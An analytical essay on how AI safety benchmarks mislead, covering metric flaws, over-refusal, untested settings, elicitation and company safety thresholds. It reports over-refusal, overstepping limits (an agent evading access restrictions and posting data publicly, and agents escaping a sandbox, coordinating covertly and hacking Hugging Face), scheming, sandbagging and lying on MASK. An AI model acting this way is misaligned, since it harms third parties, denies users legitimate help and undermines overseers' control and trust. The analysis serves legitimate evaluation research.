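The knowledge measure combined MMLU, a broad exam, with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. How closely R-Judge results tracked knowledge depended on the scoring. The official score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. Among the first nine models, the correlation for safe records had been 0.85, so a capability-correlation test on those nine would have rejected a measure that looks fine with 20.

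For the third question, the researchers ranked the models on safety, on an outside outcome and on knowledge. They removed the part of the safety and outcome rankings that knowledge predicted, then correlated what remained. The outcomes were success at customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting three kinds of jailbreak.

| | Task success | Avoids blackmail and leaks | Resists jailbreaks |
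|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (unadjusted) | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, safe records (adjusted) | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent (adjusted) | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm (adjusted) | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Only the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance stands out, and it is based on 19 models. Because models from the same company tend to be similar, Wang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole companies. The 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, or from a weak relationship to a nearly perfect one. Two further models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.9, the correlation would fall to 0.46 and the interval would include zero. The two tests also both measure compliance with harmful requests and use OpenAI models as graders. It therefore seems right to interpret the 0.72, as Wang and colleagues do, as agreement between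 two tests of much the same thing rather than as evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

With this few models, the study was likely to detect a correlation only if it was above about 0.6, so the smaller correlations don't prove that the other scores are uninformative. Each model also ran only once, and the researchers planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call the whole analysis exploratory.

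The knowledge row contradicts any simple rule that more capable models are either safer or more dangerous. When the team added newer models, the −0.44 for blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16 across 40 models, although the data are also consistent with no change in the relationship. Models with similar knowledge scores also behaved very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Knowledge exams don't measure planning or tool use, so differences in those abilities could still explain some of that gap.

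On the last question, R-Judge's official score failed. The score is $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Of the benchmark's 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives it an $F_1$ score of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. o3-mini labelled 97% of the safe records correctly, more than any other model, but scored only 0.702 because it caught just over half of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe records, is 0.5 for the program and 0.76 for o3-mini. Statisticians already knew about this weakness of $F_1$, but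 the benchmark still used $F_1$ as its headline score.

### A model that refuses everything

A refusal rate has the same weakness because it doesn't measure how a model responds to harmless requests. For example, a model might refuse 90% of harmful requests and answer 97% of harmless ones. Its developer could then make it refuse, at random, half of the requests it would otherwise have answered.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary requests answered | Average of the two |
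|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 97% | 93.5% |
| With the coin flip | 95% | 48.5% | 71.8% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Better at telling requests apart | 95% | 97% | 96% |

The coin flip halves the failure rate from 10% to 5%, as does the real improvement in the last row. Only the share of ordinary requests answered distinguishes the two. The coin flip also gives little protection, since an attacker who sends the same request four times will get past it 94% of the time.

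The model that refuses everything has the best safety score in the table and causes no harm through its answers. But customers would soon switch to another model, or the developer would make it refuse less to keep them, so its perfect score is a poor measure of how much harm people would be exposed to in practice. Refusals can also cause harm, for example when someone asks how to treat an overdose.

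Real models show a milder version of this trade-off. Desai and colleagues found that models with better scores on refusal benchmarks tend to do worse on benchmarks for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Wang and colleagues tested models on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of them, o3-mini refused 30%, and no other model refused more than 15%. Claude 3 Haiku had also ranked second of the 18 models on AgentHarm. Across the models, though, AgentHarm scores had almost no relationship with over-refusal, so blanket refusal probably doesn't explain most of the good AgentHarm scores.

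Agents can also score well on safety because they are incompetent. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as safe if the model tries it and fails. This may be how Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 30% on GPQA, close to guessing, came first. An agent's matching usefulness score would be its success at harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

Merging safety and usefulness into one number can bring back safetywashing. In a version of TruthfulQA with written answers, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model that always declined to comment would get full marks. Ren and colleagues found that this truthfulness score had a correlation of 0.33 with capability among chat models. When they multiplied the score by the share of answers that were informative, the correlation rose to 0.73. Among base models, it fell from 0.75 to 0.50. Publishing the safety and usefulness rates separately avoids this problem and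 lets readers see whether a developer achieved a higher refusal rate by turning away ordinary users.

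## Risk in settings and capability areas that were not tested

A benchmark covers only the settings its builders chose, even if it separates safe models from merely incapable or over-cautious ones. A model's use can later move outside those settings, as it did when the billing chatbot gained the ability to issue refunds.

The table lists six such moves. Anyone who relies on the old score after one of them has to make an extra assumption.

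| Where use moves | What the reader of the old score must assume | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| From chat to agents | A model that refuses to describe a harmful act will also decline to carry it out | The harm comes from an action, or from many steps that each look harmless |
| To more tools | The model will use no more power than the task needs | A broad tool is easier to use than a narrow one |
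| To longer contexts | The model will follow its first instructions to the end | The instructions are far back, or a summary has dropped them |
| To other languages | Good behaviour in English carries over | Safety training or grading was weaker in the new language |
| To internal use before release | Staff use the same system as the public | Staff use a newer model with more access or fewer safeguards |
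| To the testing environment | A test can't cause harm | The model gets out of the test |

### From answering to acting

Many behaviour tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are unlikely to predict what an agent built on the same model does. In one of their examples, a short prompt tells the model that its replacement arrives tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at a real company would find that news in an email, among unrelated material such as lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, and nobody would suggest that it could copy itself. The agent could also use tools and adjust to the results over many steps, and its software might prompt it to plan and give it a memory. Any of these differences could change its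 behaviour.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, and some of it shows only that agents are more capable than chatbots. They also cite two more relevant findings. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models usually refuse harmful requests in chat but often carry them out when run as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. The second finding is especially relevant to gaming because the training improved the chat score without fixing the model's behavior as an agent.

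An agent with access to more tools may use one with broader access than the task needs, and a refusal score can't detect this. Suppose a user asks two agents to tidy a folder. One uses a tool that can open only that folder, and the other uses a tool that can open the whole account. Both finish the job. Li and Zhao (2026) point out in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that the usual score depends only on whether the request was malicious and whether the model refused. Both facts are the same for the two agents, so any score of this form will be the same too.

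In a study cited by Li and Zhao, agents used only the least powerful tools on fewer than 15% of ordinary requests. Narrow tools tend to require details, such as which folder to open, so broad ones are easier to use. Li and Zhao also claim that no amount of training on a model's inputs and outputs can make its actions safe, because the inputs don't show what the user has authorised. That seems too strong, since a developer can write the user's permissions into the instructions. But the model may still ignore those permissions, and a refusal score wouldn't show that.

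The choice of tools can also change how a model tends to behave. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that measured how often a model schemed, meaning that it covertly worked against the people overseeing it. Removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 3%. A developer that tested the model without that tool and released it with the tool would have badly underestimated the rate of scheming.

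### Longer tasks, other languages and images

Li and colleagues cite research in which models' refusal rates changed by 30–70% once the context passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a novel. Most safety tests use far shorter prompts.

An agent that works for days will eventually fill its context window, and its software will replace the earlier text with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything", the agent continues without it. This can happen without an attack, and Li and colleagues report that it has already led to destructive actions in real use. None of the 40 agent benchmarks they reviewed tests for it.

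There is less evidence on languages. None of the 40 benchmarks systematically compares agents' behaviour across languages or cultures, and most define harm in Western, English-speaking terms. This gap doesn't show that agents behave worse in other languages. But if a model failed five times as often in a language that made up only a tenth of its use, that language would account for over a third of its failures.

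Images may also make models less safe. *DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a safety-testing project from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, sorted models into four groups by safety. The safest group on text tests scored above 77%, while the safest group on tests that combined text and images scored 65–71%. The two sets of tests used different questions and partly different models, so the images may not explain the whole gap.

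### What 40 agent benchmarks cover

The May 2026 taxonomy by Li and colleagues is the broadest survey of how researchers test agents for safety. They searched four academic databases between January and March 2026, followed citations, and read through the proceedings of five conferences. They included only benchmarks that test agents that can act, measure safety explicitly, and give enough detail for others to repeat the test.

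The first author judged which of ten kinds of risk each benchmark covered. Three AI models then reviewed the judgements and suggested no change to 99.1% of them. Li and colleagues rightly don't treat this as an independent check, because the models could see the original judgements and may have deferred to them.

Of the 40 benchmarks in the survey, 34 use a sandbox, an isolated and often simplified environment. Only five use real tools inside a sealed-off computer or run on live systems. Twenty-six give the agent a fixed, limited set of tools. Just six test for dangers that come from the agent itself, such as resisting shutdown. None is designed mainly to check whether an agent behaves consistently when a user rewords the same request.

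Li and colleagues then ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks: AgentHarm, which tests responses to harmful requests; AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which test responses to hidden instructions; and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether an agent breaks rules under pressure to meet a performance target. The table gives the unsafe rates for five of the models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
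|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the models on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, but the safest on AgentDojo. The researchers measured overall agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages about 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. They got 0.10, and inferred that the choice of benchmark can lead to contradictory conclusions about which model is safest.

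Some disagreement between tests is reasonable, because refusing to help a criminal and resisting pressure to hit a sales target are different qualities. The disagreement between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is harder to accept, because both concern hidden instructions. Three leading models failed every case on one and none on the other, and a developer could truthfully report either result.

The AgentDojo results deserve some suspicion. Li and colleagues say that very capable agents follow all instructions, including the attacker's, and they note that models ranked similarly across most of the benchmark's simulated workplaces. But a scoring mistake would produce equally consistent rankings. The conclusion depends heavily on this benchmark. If its scores were accidentally reversed, correcting them would raise W from 0.10 to about 0.56, which would be statistically significant agreement. InjecAgent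 provides little evidence either way because ten of the eleven models in the calculation scored exactly 0%. There is no direct evidence of a mistake, and Wang and colleagues' audit also found that rankings differ widely between agent benchmarks. Still, the W of 0.10 is weak evidence until somebody repeats the experiment.

Li and colleagues also argue that less realistic tests make agents look safer. OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real tools in a sealed-off computer, found unsafe behaviour in 50–86% of tasks where safety was at stake, even with harmless prompts. In ToolEmu, where a language model only pretends to be the tools, the rate was 23.9%. These figures aren't like for like:

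- The 23.9% is for the safest agent that ToolEmu's builders tested, while the 50–86% is a range.
- The two benchmarks use different tasks, and OpenAgentSafety's rate leaves out tasks in which safety wasn't at stake.
- ToolEmu dates from 2024 and OpenAgentSafety from 2026, so the agents were different too.
- Human reviewers confirmed only 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified, so its lack of realism also made agents look *less* safe in some cases.

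A fair comparison would run the same agents on the same tasks in both environments, but there is a plausible reason to expect a difference. WASP, a test of web-browsing agents, found that attackers partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, though the agents were often too incompetent to finish what the attackers wanted. The paper calls this "security by incompetence". A more capable model would lose this protection, even if the developer changed nothing else.

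### Leaders in one area that come last in another

A report can also leave out a whole kind of danger. DeepSight tested 14 models on nine of what it calls frontier risks, including manipulation, deception and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a capability test). The table gives safety rates, so higher is better.

| Model | Overall | Manipulation | Sandbagging | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
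| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 74.9% (first) | 1.1% (joint last) | 69.3% | 93.2% (first) |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% (second) | 33.3% (first) | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.4% (ninth) | 2.2% | 86.4% (first) | 54.4% (last) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 62.1% (last) | 11.1% | 71.8% | 61.8% |

WMDP tests knowledge useful for building weapons. DeepSeek-R1 also came last on AIRD, an easy benchmark on which the average model scored 96.7% and GLM-4.5-Air scored 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safety advantage in one area doesn't transfer to others.

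The overall score is a plain average of the nine, so it depends on which areas the researchers include. Without WMDP, Kimi-K2-Thinking would fall from first place to fourth. Without manipulation, its average would rise from 74.9% to 84.2%. Nobody appears to have chosen DeepSight's nine areas to favour a particular model, but a developer that picks its own areas could do so. (Exempting a model from a threshold would have a similar effect.)

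Kimi's first place on WMDP is also odd. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. If the safety rate is the share of questions a model doesn't get right, Kimi got only 7% right and must have declined or failed to answer many of them. A model that declines a question may still be able to answer it correctly, and an attacker might get the answer by asking differently.

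DeepSight's results on manipulation show that a new kind of model can have a new weakness. Models released up to January 2025 scored 30–33%. Many later models that reason at length before answering scored only 1–5%, though two models from December 2025 scored higher, at 23% and 28%. The decline could partly reflect which models the researchers picked, since there were so few. But a developer that tracked only the test for faking good behaviour under evaluation, where the average score was 95%, would have had no warning of the decline.

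### Internal use before release

A company's staff may use a model months before the public does, and some models never reach the public. Published scores cover released products, so readers have little evidence about internal models.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a staff trial of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. One user told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour getting around restrictions on outside access, then posted the results on a public website because the task instructions said to. OpenAI paused access after incidents like this one.

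No published score had covered this setting, and OpenAI said its private pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured the behaviour either. Anthropic's 24-hour test of Mythos Preview had a similar gap. OpenAI's earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions, so their good behaviour was partly due to a lack of persistence, much like that of the incompetent agents in WASP. It was therefore a poor predictor of how a model built to keep trying would behave.

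OpenAI then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. It replayed a small number of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be low-severity, including an attempt to get into other employees' computing resources without a good reason, which some readers might consider more serious. The replays focused on failures that staff had already seen, so they are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure.

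### Harm during the test itself

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and looked for the answers by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model drove most of the attack, and that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages and divide up the work.

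METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent analysis that focuses on how the agents collaborated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, so their analysis doesn't settle what OpenAI could have noticed earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

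Published scores probably did not cover this setting. OpenAI (2026) had switched off the filters that its products use to block dangerous cyber work, so that it could measure the most the models could do. The new safeguards for long-running models were also off, and the research model was never meant for release. OpenAI claims in its technical report that its production safeguards would have recognised the incident as unsafe. If so, every published score for GPT-5.6 Sol as a product could be accurate and still be irrelevant to the breach.

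The capability area, however, was well covered, since the whole purpose of the test was to measure hacking ability. OpenAI cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were getting better at long cyber operations. The scores did not measure whether the test environment could contain a model with that much ability.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has disclosed breaches by its models during evaluations that it had misconfigured. A hacking test with a faulty boundary can accurately measure a model's ability while the model does real damage.

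These cases are strong evidence that risk exists outside the tested settings, but not that anyone moved it there to improve a score. In the Hugging Face case, anyone trying to improve a score would have had reason to leave the safeguards on, since switching them off makes a model look more dangerous. The long-running model was in use because it was good at hard problems. To call either case gaming, an investigator would need evidence that pressure over a score led the company to leave the setting untested, such as a record of managers turning down a test because it might delay a release. The ignored warnings look more like poor communication than gaming. An OpenAI team saw some of the behaviour in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how much it mattered.

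### Can tests come before every new use?

OpenAI argues in its defence that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer has to combine testing with limited release, monitoring and the ability to stop. The number of possible settings supports the first claim. Two interfaces, five context lengths, ten sets of tools and twenty languages would make 2,000 combinations, and testing each one 100 times would take 200,000 trials. A single trial of a long-running agent can last hours or days.

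Outside testers are in a worse position. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large evaluations in the time available.

This defence is convincing for unexpected failures but less so for new settings. OpenAI may have had no way of knowing that its model would publish results against a user's wishes, but it knew the model would work for long periods because it had designed it to. A developer usually knows when it is about to deploy a model in a new setting, so it can test that setting, restrict what the model can do there, or start with a few users and watch closely. OpenAI did the last of these with its long-running model, so it could pause access before the problem reached customers.

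A limited start helps only if the developer notices trouble quickly. By 11 July, OpenAI's agents were running commands on the computers of Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July. By Wallich and Douglas's rule, the harm was not containable, because it took hours or days to occur and OpenAI took more than a week to detect it.

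Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal evaluations. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin while a model is still in training. This would cover part of the untested period, but each earlier test would need an environment that the model can't escape.

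## Choosing the model version, the testing effort and the threshold

A developer that tests the right setting still has to decide which version of the model to test, how much effort to put into the tests, which results to publish and what result counts as acceptable. Each decision can turn a worrying result into a reassuring one without any change to the model that customers use.

### Before or after the safeguards

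A pre-mitigation evaluation tests a model without its safeguards, and a post-mitigation evaluation tests it with them. The choice matters in a capability test because a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a set of questions about chemical weapons, and its developer treats any score above 60% as dangerous. If the model refuses half of the questions, it scores 40%, and the developer can truthfully report a result well below the limit. But anyone who gets past the refusals can still use a model that knows 80% of the answers.

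Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that neither result is enough without the other. Attackers can get around safeguards with jailbreaks, by paying to train the model further through the company's own service, or by stealing its files. The pre-mitigation result estimates what they would gain, and the post-mitigation result shows how well the safeguards hold. The two together suggest different decisions:

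| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to release, even as a download | Perhaps safe now, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| **Dangerous ability found** | Offer it only through the company's own service, and guard the files | Don't release it yet |

Many developers train helpfulness and refusal together, so a version of the model without safeguards may never have existed. In that case the developer has to build a "helpful-only" model for the test and protect it from theft.

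Bowen and colleagues tried their scheme on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP's chemistry section that were mild enough that the models almost never refused. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe, and used an automated grader to judge whether each model complied.

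| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A later summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), sets limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and stresses that both are arbitrary. GPT-4o exceeds both limits, o1 exceeds only the knowledge limit, and the other two models exceed neither. If the knowledge limit were 80%, none of the four would exceed it.

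The study illustrates the method better than it measures these models. Six requests out of 39 is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 30%, so 39 requests are too few to establish that a model's rate is below 20%. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even if released for download. A multiple-choice exam in one subject is weak evidence for that, especially since they accept that such tests can miss abilities.

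Their survey of company reports found that only OpenAI, for o1, had given detailed results for both stages. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without defining the term, and published nothing on how well the safeguards worked. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on, although customers could fine-tune two versions of it on any data they chose. Meta described its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, and the DeepSeek-V3 report contained no safety evaluation at all. Outside testers such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they couldn't get versions without them.

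Some later reports cover both. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a pre-mitigation score of 91% on WMDP's biology questions, against a human baseline of 61%, and post-mitigation results in which the model complied with almost no harmful requests in chat. But "with safeguards" is still ambiguous, because somebody may or may not be attacking them. In its framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) accepted a model for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions, or 20% when the question came with an attack on the filter. The first figure is within 1 in 20 and the second is four times as high, and xAI's framework doesn't specify which kind of question counts. (The comparison is rough, since the model itself may refuse a question that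 the filter misses.)

### How hard the tester tries

Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into getting a model to show its full ability. This can mean better instructions, more tools, more attempts, or extra training. If $s(e)$ is the model's score when the tester uses method $e$, then

$$\max_{e\,\in\,\text{methods tried}} s(e) \;\le\; \max_{e\,\in\,\text{all methods}} s(e)$$

The left side is the score the tester can report, and the right side is what a determined attacker might eventually achieve. Capability tests therefore give only lower bounds, as Barnett and Thiergart argued. Trying fewer methods either lowers the left side or leaves it unchanged, so a low-effort test can make a model look safer but not more dangerous. The bound isn't guaranteed, because leaked questions and lucky guesses can raise a score above the model's real ability.

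Allowing more attempts per task can raise a score substantially. A model that succeeds at a task 15% of the time will succeed at least once in eight independent attempts with probability $1 - 0.85^8$, or 73%. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. The multiple-attempt score is more relevant to hacking, where an attacker can try eight exploits and see which one works, than to making toxins, where someone with eight recipes may have no safe way to find out which is right.

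Two competent testers can also get very different results from the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from its Sonnet 3.6 model, while METR had already got 0.51. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's test. The gap between testers was ten times the gap between models, and a reader could not have learned this from Anthropic's figures alone.

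Elicitation can be weak even if nobody holds back deliberately. Good elicitation takes skilled staff and weeks of work, and a company that does it well may get a higher score and have to build safeguards. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict that companies do too little of it. The AI model being tested might also hold back, which is one form of sandbagging.

Bowen and colleagues recommend treating every result as a lower bound and leaving a safety margin. This is sensible, but a margin only works if it is bigger than the shortfall, and a single tester doesn't know how big the shortfall is. If Anthropic had set a limit of 0.5 on those research tasks and required a margin of 0.2, its own score of 0.21 would have passed and METR's 0.51 would have failed.

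Tests of safeguards have the same weakness, since a tester who makes little effort to get around them will find few ways to do so. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 post from the watchdog blog AI Lab Watch, describes an example. xAI had reported that Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful requests, even under attack. About a week later, the model still complied with a plain request for instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent. The blogger guesses that xAI's test consisted mostly of requests that openly stated a wish to do harm. One request proves little about the overall rate, but such a plain request would have been very unlikely to succeed if the reported rates were accurate.

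### Publishing the best of several results

A developer can also test a model many times and publish the result it likes. Suppose a developer is allowed to release a model only if it lies on fewer than 50% of test questions, and the model's true rate is 51%. Each test uses 1,000 fresh questions.

| Tests run | Average of the best result | Chance that at least one test passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 25% |
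| 2 | 50.1% | 44% |
| 5 | 49.2% | 77% |
| 10 | 48.6% | 95% |

The best result improves by only a couple of points, but near a limit, that is enough to turn a probable fail into a near-certain pass. Repeating the test on the same 1,000 questions would help the company less, because only the randomness in the model's answers would change. Testing several variants of the model might help it more, because the variants themselves differ. Choosing the best variant is reasonable, but its score is partly luck, so the company should retest it before reporting a result.

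The best-known case involves a capability ranking, not a safety one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the operators of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard since renamed LMArena, had let a few large companies test unreleased variants in private and publish only the scores they chose. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would have been about 10 points too high on average. The operators disputed parts of the study. The study is good evidence that companies select among variants when a ranking matters to them, but no comparable study has counted unpublished runs of safety tests.

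A flattering score can also result from a mistake. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier refusal results, which were supposed to cover six languages, came only from the English prompts. With all six languages included, the two versions of Grok 4.1 answered 7% and 5% of harmful requests, whereas xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) had reported 0% for Grok Code Fast 1. xAI disclosed the error and warned against comparing the new figures with the old ones.

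### xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty

xAI's framework of 20 August 2025 contained a numerical limit on a model's behaviour, which is rare. To be acceptable for release, a model had to have a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

MASK compares two answers to the same question. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the model the question neutrally. If the model tells the tourist yes and the tester no, it has lied. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. The rest include evasions, refusals and questions on which it has no consistent belief, so a dishonesty rate of 49% doesn't mean the model was honest on the other 51%. Grok 2 lied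 on 63% of the questions and was honest on 14%.

| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% (modified test) |

xAI dated the card for Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, six days after the framework. It reported the 71.9% and explained that it had built the model for coding agents and didn't expect wide use as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It added that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at dangerous tasks. It also suggested that safety training might be partly to blame, because this taught the model to answer everything except clear requests for prohibited help.

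The framework made no exception for coding models, and xAI notes in the model's card that people can use it for general chat. Model Republic argues that loss of control is, if anything, a bigger worry with agents. In The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". The accusation is only half right, because xAI published the score but didn't mention in the card the limit that the score exceeded.

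The breach is better evidence of how committed xAI is to its limit than of how dangerous the model is, since a model could exceed the limit and do little harm. MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. A model with secret aims could have good reason to answer honestly in a test, so a dangerous model could still meet the limit. AI Lab Watch made this objection and also called the 50% limit far too high.

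Grok 4 Fast may also have breached the limit. Microsoft's customer catalogue page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, lists a rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without, and recommends turning reasoning on. Whether the model met the limit therefore depends on which mode one counts.

Grok 4.1 only just met the limit in both modes. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three points, so the true rate could be half or more despite the 49% score. Model Republic mistakenly calls the 49% an honesty rate. One score just inside a limit isn't evidence of manipulation, though a cluster of such scores across many models might be. xAI also wrote that honesty training reduced the rate at which Grok 4.1 lied. This may well be true compared with the same model before that training, but the rate was still higher than Grok 4's.

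Grok 4.20's score of 27% comes from a modified version of MASK, and xAI didn't describe the changes. For comparison, the card lists Grok 4 at 43%, the same as on the original test. Either xAI reran Grok 4 on the modified test and happened to get the same result, or it compared scores from two different tests. If the tests were different, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the apparently large improvement is real. There is no MASK score for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode, because the test interferes with the instructions that its agents need.

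xAI (2025) kept the 50% limit in a new framework dated 30 December. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026 mentions neither MASK nor any other numerical limit on risk. Instead, xAI promises to review "risk tiers", which it doesn't define there, and to reach an overall judgement. Its latest published score had been well under 50%, so this doesn't look like an escape from a limit it was about to miss. But a future score can't breach a limit that no longer has a number. xAI still runs the test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a version called MASK-Rectified, and the company corrected its MASK results five days after the card's original date.

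### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic changed the consequence of a score rather than the threshold. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had used thresholds that trigger safeguards or a pause, as such frameworks usually do. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the core commitment to pause development when the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said one reason for changing it was that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Model Republic. He said that admitting to those capabilities could force a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on, but he didn't believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't sensibly make such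 commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's argument fits the multitask model. Weakening the reward for a low capability score should reduce the temptation to produce one, so Anthropic's tests may have become more trustworthy as its promise to act on them weakened. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview posed a higher overall risk than earlier models, despite better test results. That candour is encouraging, although Anthropic might have said the same under the old policy. But if pressure distorts a company's judgement of its own models, the obvious remedy is to have somebody else judge them. Removing the consequences of the judgement has much greater drawbacks.

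In July 2024, the critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors in billion-dollar training runs wouldn't tolerate the cost. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The experts complained of shifting standards and urged Anthropic to restore its commitment, but still gave its safety framework a B-, the highest grade of the nine.

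A company can also keep the wording of a threshold but dispute its meaning. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. On a plain reading of OpenAI's framework, that classification required safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, both outside commentators, thought the wording was clear. No independent body existed to settle the question before release.

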